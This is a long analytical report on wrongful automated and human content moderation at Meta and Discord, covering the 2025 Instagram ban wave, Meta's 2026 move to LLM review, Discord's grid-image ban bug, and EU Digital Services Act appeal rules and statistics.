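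The post stayed up because the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts an extra review. Specialists then considered the whole speech and concluded that the politician was exaggerating to make a political point. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed in April 2024.

The specialists had more time and context than the ordinary reviewers, and their decision determined what happened to the post. The Colombian user got no such review until the Board stepped in. The comment had only three views when Meta removed it, and two successive decisions about it were wrong. If the second reviewer in the Pakistani case had been choosing videos for a bank, and a colleague had agreed, software could have removed the speech from every page that reported it.

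### The bans of 2025

When a platform bans an account, the user loses all their posts and contacts at once. In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, many for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

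Users learned which rule they had supposedly broken but not which post had broken it, so they could not explain the post. According to a local television report in the AI Incident Database, a children's intensive care nurse in California received a notice in July that her account or her activity on it violated the standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. A 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC calls Lucia, could only guess that the software had reacted to a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops.

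Many users believed that AI handled their appeals as well. One person wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta sent the same message each time, stating that it had reviewed and confirmed the decision. Some users who paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, complained that the staff could not help. Others got no decision. Instagram told a Calgary DJ that his appeal would take one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130, according to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*.

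Meta did not tell the BBC how it had handled these appeals, but a person seems to have been involved in at least one. Instagram banned Ryan, a former London teacher whose name the BBC changed, in May 2025. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rule on child sexual exploitation. At the end of July Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. By Meta's own account, the moderator had confirmed a false accusation. Nobody outside the company knows what the moderator saw or how long the check took.

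Meta often responded faster to the BBC's questions than to users' appeals. Lucia had been locked out for just over two weeks when the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Meta restored her account about seven hours later, without an explanation. Yassmine Boussihmed, who sold dresses through Instagram in the Netherlands, lost her account in April and got it back in the week the BBC asked about it.

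Some of these corrections did not last. Five minutes after restoring Boussihmed's accounts, Instagram suspended her personal one again. Within hours of the BBC's enquiry, Ryan lost his Instagram account for a second time, along with his Facebook account, which Facebook restored two days later. Someone had evidently reversed the bans without removing their cause, much as Meta's reviewers restored copies of the cartoon but left the original in the bank.

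The quick restorations suggest that Meta could resolve at least some cases within a day once the right person looked at them. They do not show how many bans were wrong, because people who broke the rule also have reason to complain, and journalists choose the cases they find most credible. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Even if 99% of those removals were correct, more than 6,000 would have been mistakes.

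Meta admitted an error that had banned Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied any wider problem. Between 17 July and the BBC's report in August, it changed its policy on child sexual exploitation three times. It did not say whether the changes were related to the bans.

### What courts and the Oversight Board have done since

No court is publicly known to have ruled on a ban from the 2025 wave, but a ruling in a different dispute suggests American users would struggle to win. In April 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the influencer Andrew Tate and his brother over six closed Instagram accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sheds Influencer Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Over Instagram Ban* (2026) lists three obstacles: the First Amendment, Instagram's terms of use and Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over how they moderate content. Meta had banned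 the brothers under a different rule, but a nurse who sued over a false accusation would probably face the same defences.

The Oversight Board could not take appeals from banned users, since its charter covers individual posts. In June 2026 it decided its first case about a permanent ban, which Meta had referred as a pilot. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. Meta removed a sexual insult against her after their first request for a review, but dealt with the two threats only after their second.

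She had relied on personal contacts, just as banned users had relied on the BBC. The Board received more than 750 valid public comments on the case, many from people who denied posting anything like the child abuse material Meta had accused them of posting. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board treated these accounts as anecdotal but concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the decision through the same automated process again.

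This is true of any reviewer who repeats the same steps with the same information. A second check catches mistakes only if it adds something, such as the user's explanation, a specialist's knowledge or a different method. The Oversight Board wants users to be able to write down their reasons and human reviewers to take the borderline cases first, but it did not demand human review of every appeal. In an earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board also argued that users should be able to supply context whether the moderator is human or AI.

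Mistakes matter more on Instagram because it has few penalties milder than a permanent ban. Facebook can suspend an account temporarily, but Instagram's only step before a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can use. For the most serious violations, Meta can close an account after a single post.

The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these points as principles for the whole industry, not as formal recommendations that Meta has to answer. Even formal recommendations leave the company a lot of discretion. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had committed to implement, or would explore the feasibility of, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

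### What Meta is handing to AI

On 19 March 2026, while the Board was considering that case, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and use fewer outside contractors as reviewers (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these contractors come from companies such as Accenture. The new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

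| Work | Who does it under the plan |
|---|---|
| Repetitive review of graphic content | Mostly AI |
| Drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics | Mostly AI |
| Explaining removals to users and showing them how to appeal | An AI support assistant, usually within five seconds |
| Designing, training and evaluating the AI | People |
| Appeals against disabled accounts | People "play a key role" |
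| Reports to the police | People "play a key role" |

The wording on appeals is vague, because "a key role" could also describe someone who approves batches of AI verdicts. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises a firmer statement from Meta's Transparency Center that human experts still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. That would answer one of the main complaints of 2025 if the experts have enough time and can see the post in question, but it would not help people who never manage to appeal.

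Meta had already made a similar distinction in 2025, when it was automating the internal reviews that check new products for risks and said that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". NPR (2025) saw internal documents showing that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people and violent content.

Meta reported that in early tests the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. It said the AI detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said the AI works in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its previous coverage was about 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed the current methods.

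In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed much of this plan. They thought it could reduce wrongful removals, poor explanations and weak moderation in smaller languages, all problems the Board had raised for years. They also warned of bias and of trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

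### Where "half" and "90%" come from

Language models had taken over about 50% of Meta's human review requests in 2026, and human review of certain types of content might fall by more than 90%, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article of 25 June. People still usually handled appeals. The newspaper attributed the figures to four people familiar with the matter. From these figures, many outlets reported that month that AI had replaced half of Meta's human moderation and would soon do over 90% of it.

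Two other accounts, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, keep the limit to certain types of content, although The Decoder dates the first half of the change to 2025. Later accounts omit the limit. Social Media Today attributed the 50% figure to Meta and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*, an AI-generated summary in a database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also gives a general target above 90%.

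The missing words change the result considerably. Suppose these types of content make up 40% of review requests. If AI takes 90% of those and half of the rest, its overall share is 66% (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%). The figures count requests for review, so they do not show that half the moderators have gone or that people used to make every decision.

The newspaper's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality instead.

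### Whether fewer reviewers could mean fewer mistakes

Meta's argument deserves to be taken seriously. The alternative to its software is often a contractor with a few seconds per post and a target to meet. People made the original mistake with the cartoon, misread the Pakistani speech and confirmed Ryan's ban. A language model doesn't get tired, and it can consider the caption and the surrounding conversation each time. If it makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, fewer people wrongly lose posts and accounts. Giving contractors more time might also reduce mistakes, but users benefit only if Meta pays for that time.

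Meta says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more real violations. It gave these numbers in June and again in November, when employees described a much worse situation to The Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary of the Guardian report, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. The employees complained that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get a wrongful removal reversed.

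Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some groups fare worse. The following numbers are invented:

| Language of the post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 90 | 72 | −20% |
| Other languages | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| All | 100 | 87 | −13% |

Meta's own figures suggest that mistakes fell much more in some areas than in others. It reported over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation. If its other tests are comparable, some areas must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse.

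The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions Meta makes. If it made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions, it would make about as many mistakes as before. Infobae reported a related concern from the employees, that AI acts much faster than a person, so each fault reaches more users. A single model may also repeat the same mistake on similar posts, as the image bank did with the cartoon, whereas contractors make different mistakes from one another.

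Evidence from outside Meta is too limited to settle the matter. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase may be because more people had heard of the group, and its records do not establish that every decision was wrong or made by AI. Across all platforms, the group documented replies to only 98 of 296 reported appeals and could not tell whether a person had written them.

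A fair test would start with a random sample of posts that both the AI and the contractors have judged. Specialists with enough time would then decide each case without knowing who had made which decision. Meta would need to publish:

- wrongful removals and missed violations separately, as rates and as totals, for each rule and language
- the number of accounts disabled under each rule, how many users appealed, whether a person decided, and how many got their accounts back
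- for each repeated error, how many posts or accounts it affected and how long it continued after the first successful appeal

The sample should include people who never appealed. Meta could also switch similar languages to AI in different months and compare them, which would help separate the effect of the software from that of a new rule or a news event. Meta should already have some of these figures, because it promised not to deploy a system until the system had consistently beaten the current methods. But Infobae noted that the published accounts of Meta's 13% figure do not explain how the company ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

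## Discord in 2026: accounts that reviewers cleared but that stayed banned

A correct review helps a banned user only if the platform restores the account. Discord is a chat service that more than 90 million people use every day, many of them to talk about video games. In July 2026 it admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts since May, and that the bans had stayed in place even after its staff cleared the users. Discord explained the fault in a series of posts on X, which donn copied in full to the discussion forum Tildes under the title *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*.

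### How a chessboard can match a prohibited image

Discord compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known child abuse material. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) explains that the company uses PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, for this. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the US, had more than 6.3 million fingerprints in its database at the time. The database holds only the fingerprints, so platforms can search for an illegal picture without keeping a copy of it.

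Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of fingerprint. Cryptographic hashing finds only exact copies, so an offender can evade it by saving the picture at a slightly lower quality. Perceptual hashing also finds very similar images, which makes it harder to evade, but it can match two unrelated pictures.

PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes how perceptual hashing typically works. The software converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to a very low resolution and divides it into squares. It then gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours.

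In a simplified version, the software reduces every image to eight rows of eight squares and compares each square with the one to its right. It writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 otherwise. Eight rows of seven comparisons produce a fingerprint of 56 digits. The software then counts how many digits differ between two fingerprints and reports a match if no more than, say, six do.

The first row of a chessboard becomes 1010101 and the second 0101010. A green and white board produces the same digits as a brown and cream one because the first step removes colour. A spreadsheet can also turn into rows of alternating digits once its numbers have become too small to matter, and so can an inventory in the game Minecraft, which shows a player's items in a grid of slots. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* similarly explains that these images all consist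 of evenly spaced cells with strong contrast.

This explains why grids resemble one another, but the bank must also have contained something similar. Level Up's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* mentions speculation that people had used grid layouts to disguise illegal pictures. A sheet of thumbnails could have a similar fingerprint. Someone may also have added a harmless grid to the bank by mistake, as happened with the police cartoon on Facebook. Discord's posts do not confirm either explanation.

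The posts don't specify the software either. Discord uses both PhotoDNA and a machine learning model that estimates how similar two images are based on what they depict, and the term in its posts, "similarity matching", could refer to either. One participant in the Tildes discussion suspected the model, because PhotoDNA makes few errors when a company sets it up properly. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) noted that Discord seemed to avoid the word "AI", although it had previously written about using AI for moderation.

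Discord (2024) told a group of US senators that before it adopts another organisation's database of fingerprints, it works with that organisation to make sure that a high percentage of them identify real violations. But even the fingerprint of an illegal picture can match a harmless one, such as a picture of a chessboard. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* also warns that outsiders may find such databases difficult to scrutinise.

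Even rare errors add up at this scale. Suppose a harmless image has a one in a trillion chance of matching any particular fingerprint. Against 6.3 million fingerprints, its chance of matching at least one is about six in a million. If users upload ten million images a day, the software will flag about 60 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless images but miss more altered copies of illegal ones. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns intimate images shared without consent, therefore recommends more human review where a platform sets its software to catch as many prohibited images as possible.

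### A pause that became a ban

Discord's procedure accounts for false positives. While a member of its Trust & Safety team checks a flagged image, the user cannot upload anything. If the image turns out to be illegal, Discord bans the user permanently and reports them to NCMEC. Otherwise the user should be able to upload again.

From May 2026, a bug banned users when the system should only have paused their uploads. It also stopped the system from lifting the bans when staff cleared the accounts.

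| Stage | Discord's intended procedure | What happened, according to Discord | What happened, according to some press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds a match | Uploads pause | The account is banned | The account is banned |
| Staff review | A person checks the image | A person checks the image and clears the account | Nobody checks |
| Afterwards | Uploads resume if the image is harmless | The ban stays | The ban stays |

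Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May to the end of the week before its announcement, and about 200 more over the following weekend. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, attributed only the weekend bans to "grid-like images", although many headlines blamed grids for all of the bans. He put the earlier bans at about 8,000 and said they concerned "other benign images", according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. Grids therefore account for about 2% of the total, and Discord did not say what the other images showed.

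The weekend that drew attention to the problem was probably no worse than the weeks before it. Even if the bug appeared as early as 1 May, Discord had wrongly banned an average of almost 130 accounts a day by early July, compared with about 100 a day over the weekend. The weekend stood out because many of the banned users had posted similar pictures and could recognise a pattern. Someone who loses an account over a holiday photograph has little reason to suspect a fault that affects thousands of others.

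Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* traces the controversy to a user called tallcowyt, who warned on X that Discord was banning people for any image of a square grid. Other users had been complaining for about a week when Discord responded. The company acknowledged that it should have caught the problem sooner.

Windows Central also called the number of bans very small next to Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, though it looks larger next to the number of accounts Discord normally bans. According to its transparency report, Discord disabled 861,627 accounts for sexualised content involving children between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 70,000 a month. The bug wrongly banned about 4,000 accounts a month, but Discord did not say how many of them it had flagged under that rule.

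### Whether anyone reviewed the accounts

Level Up reported that the glitch bypassed human review and locked accounts automatically. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, also says the images bypassed human review. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) instead gives Discord's explanation, that the bug kept cleared accounts from being restored.

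The evidence favours Discord's version, that its staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts". Level Up and PhotographyTalk contradict this, but both rely on the same statement in which Discord wrote it. Discord has an interest in showing that people were involved, but it gained little by admitting that it had kept thousands of users locked out after finding that they had done nothing wrong.

The press version is right about the order of events, since Discord banned the accounts before anyone had looked at the image. Discord's statement that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken" was therefore untrue for these accounts. Even under the intended procedure, the pause on uploads comes before the review. Discord did not publish how long the reviews took, or whether staff had cleared all 8,400 accounts before users began to complain.

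The two versions call for different remedies. If the system had skipped the review, Discord could have solved the problem by restoring it, but if staff did clear the accounts, adding reviewers or giving them more time would not have reopened any of them. Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and by Discord's account no reviewer did.

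The reviewers may have been right about all of these accounts, but their decisions did not end any of the bans. The total does not measure the reviewers' accuracy. It leaves out any user whose harmless picture a reviewer mistook for an illegal one, because Discord would have treated that ban as correct.

If Discord followed its procedure, the reviewers still spared thousands of innocent people a report for child abuse. The company reports users to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement, after staff confirm that an image is illegal. Discord has not said in its posts whether it reported anyone by mistake.

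### The count that would have caught it

The usual measures of human review would have missed this fault because it occurred after the reviewer's decision, where those measures end. Every cleared account counts as an override, so going by the override rate, reviewers would have appeared to be correcting the software. If Discord had planted harmless images in the queue to test reviewers, they could have cleared them all and earned a perfect score.

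Discord needed to count the accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned. A simple version would work like this:

1. When a reviewer clears an account, the system records the account, the flag and the time.
2. An hour later, a separate program checks whether the user can log in and upload images.
3. The program leaves out accounts with a valid ban for some other violation.
4. If any accounts remain, it alerts an engineer who has the authority to reopen them and to stop further bans.

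The number of accounts that reviewers have cleared but that remain banned should normally be zero. At Discord, with almost 130 wrongful bans a day, it would have risen into the hundreds within days if staff reviewed the flags promptly. Discord probably had the data to track this number, because it could state how many accounts were affected soon after the complaints spread. An alert based on the number must also lead to a prompt correction, which Facebook's alert about the police cartoon did not.

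Discord could also have counted the accounts banned after a similarity match without a reviewer's confirmation, which would have revealed the problem even earlier. This count would also catch the failure that the press described, in which nobody reviews the account. Before releasing new code, engineers could test the whole sequence by flagging a harmless picture on a test account, clearing it as a reviewer would, and trying to upload another.

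### After the apology

Vishnevskiy apologised and said that Discord had fixed the bug and unbanned everyone affected. The company added that it was working on better safeguards so that "this can't quietly happen again". It did not describe the safeguards, so users cannot tell whether Discord now checks the status of accounts against its reviewers' decisions.

Some users disputed that everyone had their accounts back. Level Up found people in the comments under Discord's posts who were still locked out, and Windows Central reported that a community note on X, a correction written by users, contradicted the company. These people may have lost their accounts for other reasons, or Discord may have missed some accounts the bug affected. Discord asked anyone with a remaining problem to reply to its posts on X, which required an account on another platform.

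Little is known about what Discord told users when it banned them. According to Dellinger, one user claimed that Discord permanently suspended their account for alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. If Discord told other banned users the same thing, it accused people of a serious crime before anyone had looked at the picture, and did not withdraw the accusation after a reviewer had rejected it. Discord's public explanation in July covered how the system had failed but not which image it had flagged for each user.

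In an earlier wave of wrongful bans, Discord's support staff did reopen accounts. TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation* reports that users lost their accounts over alleged child safety violations. They suspected that an announcement of a new character outfit on the server of the game Marvel Rivals had triggered the bans. People who explained this connection to support staff got their accounts back. Discord later apologised by email and gave them free access to Nitro, its paid subscription. Its posts of July 2026 offered no compensation, although some users may have been locked out for two months.

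The outside records of the 2026 incident add little to what Discord disclosed. The AI Incident Database lists an article in The Verge and Discord's own posts, and the OECD's summary draws on news coverage. Neither organisation examined the logs that would show when a reviewer cleared each account and when the user got it back. Discord's transparency report ends in March 2026, before the bug appeared. A later edition could show whether the company counts the 8,400 bans as enforcement of its rules or as mistakes.

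## The European rule that software alone may not decide an appeal

The users whom Discord wrongly banned depended on the company to notice its own error. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets people complain to the platform about a removed post, a suspended account or a refusal to remove something they reported. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automated means alone.

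A platform may still use software alone for the original decision to remove a post or close an account. Human supervision of complaints is one of the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR calls for when a law permits automated decisions. Two other EU laws go further for particular material. The Copyright Directive requires human review when users dispute the blocking of an upload, and the regulation on terrorist content requires human oversight and verification of the technical tools that platforms use to find such content.

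### What counts as supervision

The wording of Article 20(6) fits very different arrangements. A trained person could read every complaint, look at the post and decide. Software could instead propose each verdict for a person to approve, perhaps within seconds. With still less human involvement, software could propose every verdict while a qualified team writes its instructions, checks a sample and steps in when errors increase.

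The phrase about automated means suggests that a person must review every complaint, because software alone decides any complaint that nobody looks at, even if someone supervises the software well. But "supervision" suggests a more managerial role, in which staff oversee work they do not do themselves. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified" or set a minimum time per complaint.

The legal scholar Pietro Ortolani thinks the article allows anything from qualified moderators to a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman read it as requiring systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who would improve the software and the explanations users receive. They don't think a large number of reviewers would achieve this. In their view, a reviewer does little for users' dignity when moderators work in poor conditions, and the Act already provides accountability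 through its liability rules and regulators.

The Colombian police cartoon supports their reading. Reviewers granted 210 appeals one at a time while the image stayed in the bank. A team responsible for the whole process might have removed it after the first few. But when someone loses an account over a single misread photograph, there is no pattern for such a team to notice, and no person sees the complaint unless it falls within the sample.

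### One photograph, from removal to restoration

Facebook removed an artistic nude picture by a photographer in Czechia, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. In December 2025 the photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that reviews platforms' decisions free for users. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), its reviewers disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

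The Act sets different requirements at each step of such a dispute:

| Step | What the Act requires | Whether a person must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The platform sends the user its reasons | No, apart from the special rules mentioned above |
| Internal complaint | The platform accepts complaints free of charge for at least six months and decides them promptly and without arbitrariness | Yes, at least as a supervisor |
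| Out-of-court dispute | An independent, expert body decides, normally within 90 days, and the platform cooperates in good faith | The Act requires expertise; at the Appeals Centre, a team of experts reviews the content |
| After the decision | The platform considers the decision in good faith but need not follow it | Not specified |

Software could therefore have lawfully removed the photograph by itself, but Facebook then had to explain why. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises Article 17 of the Act as requiring the explanation to cover the facts, the rule, the ways to challenge the decision and whether the platform used automated means. Article 20 does not require platforms to tell users who or what decided their complaint. The photographer could therefore learn that software had removed the picture, but not whether anyone had looked at it again. The Appeals Centre does not describe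 how Facebook handled the internal complaint either.

Ireland's media regulator certified the Appeals Centre. The centre's start-up money came from a one-time grant by the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, but the centre says it is independent of Meta, according to RTÉ. It does not accept disputes over child sexual abuse material. Its representative confirmed in an interview with the Polish newspaper *Dziennik Gazeta Prawna*, *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, that it turns away even people whom a platform banned by mistake over such material, so many of the users who lost their Instagram accounts in 2025 could not have used it.

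### What happened to 45 million complaints

Since July 2025, platforms have had to report their moderation figures in a common format. The first reports were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' filings for the second half of 2025. Users fully or partly won 17.7 million of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a known outcome, or 39.1%.

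| Platform | Complaints | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| All platforms that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

Online shops raise the average, probably because they restore many product listings after a second review. For TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube combined, the rate is about 35%.

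The European Commission reported a lower figure in February 2026, saying that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the Act took effect. This figure covers a much longer period and may also treat missing outcomes differently. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in the second half of 2025 but did not disclose how it decided them, so Maynard left them out. Counting them as complaints but not as reversals would lower the 39.1% to 28%.

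A platform with a high reversal rate may make many mistakes in its initial decisions, or it may handle complaints generously. YouTube has a low rate, and it reported more than 1.5 million suspensions under a provision of the Act that lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly submit obviously unfounded ones. It may receive an unusual number of hopeless complaints, or it may dismiss too many good ones.

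The totals can also be used to estimate how many people it would take to examine every complaint. At one minute each, 45.3 million complaints would take 755,000 hours. If a reviewer works 1,000 hours in half a year, the platforms would need about 755 full-time reviewers between them, or about 3,800 at five minutes per complaint. They would need more in practice, because complaints come in many languages and people might complain more often if they expected someone to read their case. But these estimates are far below the 83,000 moderators that TikTok alone would need to watch every upload. So volume, though a good reason to automate the first decision, is a much weaker reason to automate the appeal.

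### Why out-of-court disputes look so different

Very few people take their complaints to an out-of-court body. The platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes for the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 of these disputes and ruled against the platform in 6,641 (85.5%).

Independent reviewers and platforms see different groups of cases, so the gap in success rates does not show that independent reviewers find more than twice as many mistakes. People with a weak case have less reason to continue after losing once, which raises the later success rate. Successful internal complaints lower it, because they remove many of the clearest mistakes before an outside body sees them.

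The disputes also concern different things. In 39% of the eligible disputes at the Appeals Centre, someone wanted a platform to remove content that it had left up. Many of these disputes came from organisations that specialise in hate speech and know which posts break the rules. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three such organisations and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them.

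The largest distortion comes from missing evidence. The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and can decide in the user's favour by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. From April 2025 to March 2026 it made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| User won after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform won after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |

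Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone at the centre had seen the content. They won 63% of reviewed disputes about content that a platform had left up, 52% of those about removed content and 35% of those about suspended accounts. The figure for suspended accounts is based on fewer than 150 decisions, although more than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned accounts.

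Nobody can judge the merits of the default cases without the content. If users had won them as often as they won reviewed cases of the same type, they would have won about 47% of all the centre's decisions instead of 88%, since most defaults concern suspended accounts. This rough estimate is too low if platforms are more willing to send content when they expect to win.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports the same pattern at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66% of decisions were based on the fact that information was missing, and users won nearly all of these. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors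 work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in the system's success. Still, both dispute bodies disagreed with the platforms in most of the cases where they examined the content.

### Platforms that cannot find the post

Platforms sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they cannot find the post that led to a suspension, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. In other cases they send something less useful, such as the user's profile biography. The centre rejects some platforms' argument that the Act's dispute system does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly prohibited content.

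YouTube disputed the centre's first report, published in October 2025, saying the centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. This is a fair objection to treating default decisions as proof of bad moderation. But YouTube had not sent the centre anything to review by then. It has since signed a data-sharing agreement and supplied its first cases.

The missing posts also raise doubts about the internal complaints, because if a platform cannot find the post that led to a ban, its reviewer may not have been able to examine it either. Alternatively, the post may have been deleted after the review, or the staff who deal with outside bodies may lack access to the right system. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms find it hard to track a moderation decision from beginning to end, which makes it harder to compile an account's history.

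A default decision often does little for the user, because the platform does not have to follow it. Hughes (2026), the Appeals Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that decisions still matter. He believes good faith obliges platforms to consider each decision and to tell both the user and the dispute body whether they have carried it out. Compliance varies widely. TikTok handled the content in line with the recommendation of the dispute body User Rights in almost 90% of cases, and Meta did so in around 13%.

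### Exactly 30 minutes

None of these figures show whether a person helped decide the internal complaints. HateAid's *Rights without reach* looked for signs of this from outside the platforms. HateAid is a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X because its lawyers considered them illegal. It also filed 134 internal complaints.

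In 2024 TikTok decided 76% of these complaints after exactly 30 minutes. Other decisions came after multiples of 30 minutes, such as 1 day, 7 hours and 30 minutes. People do not work so regularly, so software must have controlled at least the timing of the answers. Moderators could still have made the decisions, with a system checking each case every half hour and sending any verdict entered by then. TikTok could settle the question by showing when a moderator opened each complaint and what they decided.

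According to TikTok's transparency report, software first compares a report of illegal content with the platform's guidelines, and a moderator considers whether the post is illegal only if the software finds no violation. Article 20(6) does not apply to the handling of these initial reports. But if this description is accurate, a person should already have seen the posts that TikTok declined to remove when HateAid complained about them.

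X decided 88% of HateAid's complaints within an hour and 30% of its initial reports within ten minutes. X states that all reports and complaints go through human oversight, but HateAid questions how this could happen within a few minutes. A moderator with an empty queue could read a short insult and decide the report in that time, but probably couldn't research an unfamiliar political reference. The ten-minute figure also covers only initial reports, which X may decide by software as long as it tells the person who made the report.

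The results suggest that a review should not be judged by whether a person seems to have done it. HateAid took the slower handling of reports at Facebook and Instagram as a sign that people assessed them. Yet in 2025 Facebook granted only 6% of HateAid's complaints and Instagram none, while X granted about a fifth. A year earlier, Facebook had granted 37.5% and Instagram 33%. Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, which may explain part of the fall, although a company's own rules do not change what is illegal. The sample is also small, and HateAid does not present it as representative.

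### What the auditors tested

The Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the auditors can see records that users cannot. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines.

Auditors gave several negative opinions on Article 20, mostly because some platforms took too long to handle complaints or to tell users the outcome. The share of negative opinions on the duty to inform users rose from 15% to 24% within a year. Some platforms also restricted access to the underlying content or account data too early, which could leave a later reviewer with nothing to examine.

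Of the auditors' opinions on Article 20(6), 90% were positive, 10% were positive with comments and none were negative. X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation. The negative opinions on Article 20 are therefore evidence of slow complaint handling, not of platforms deciding complaints without people.

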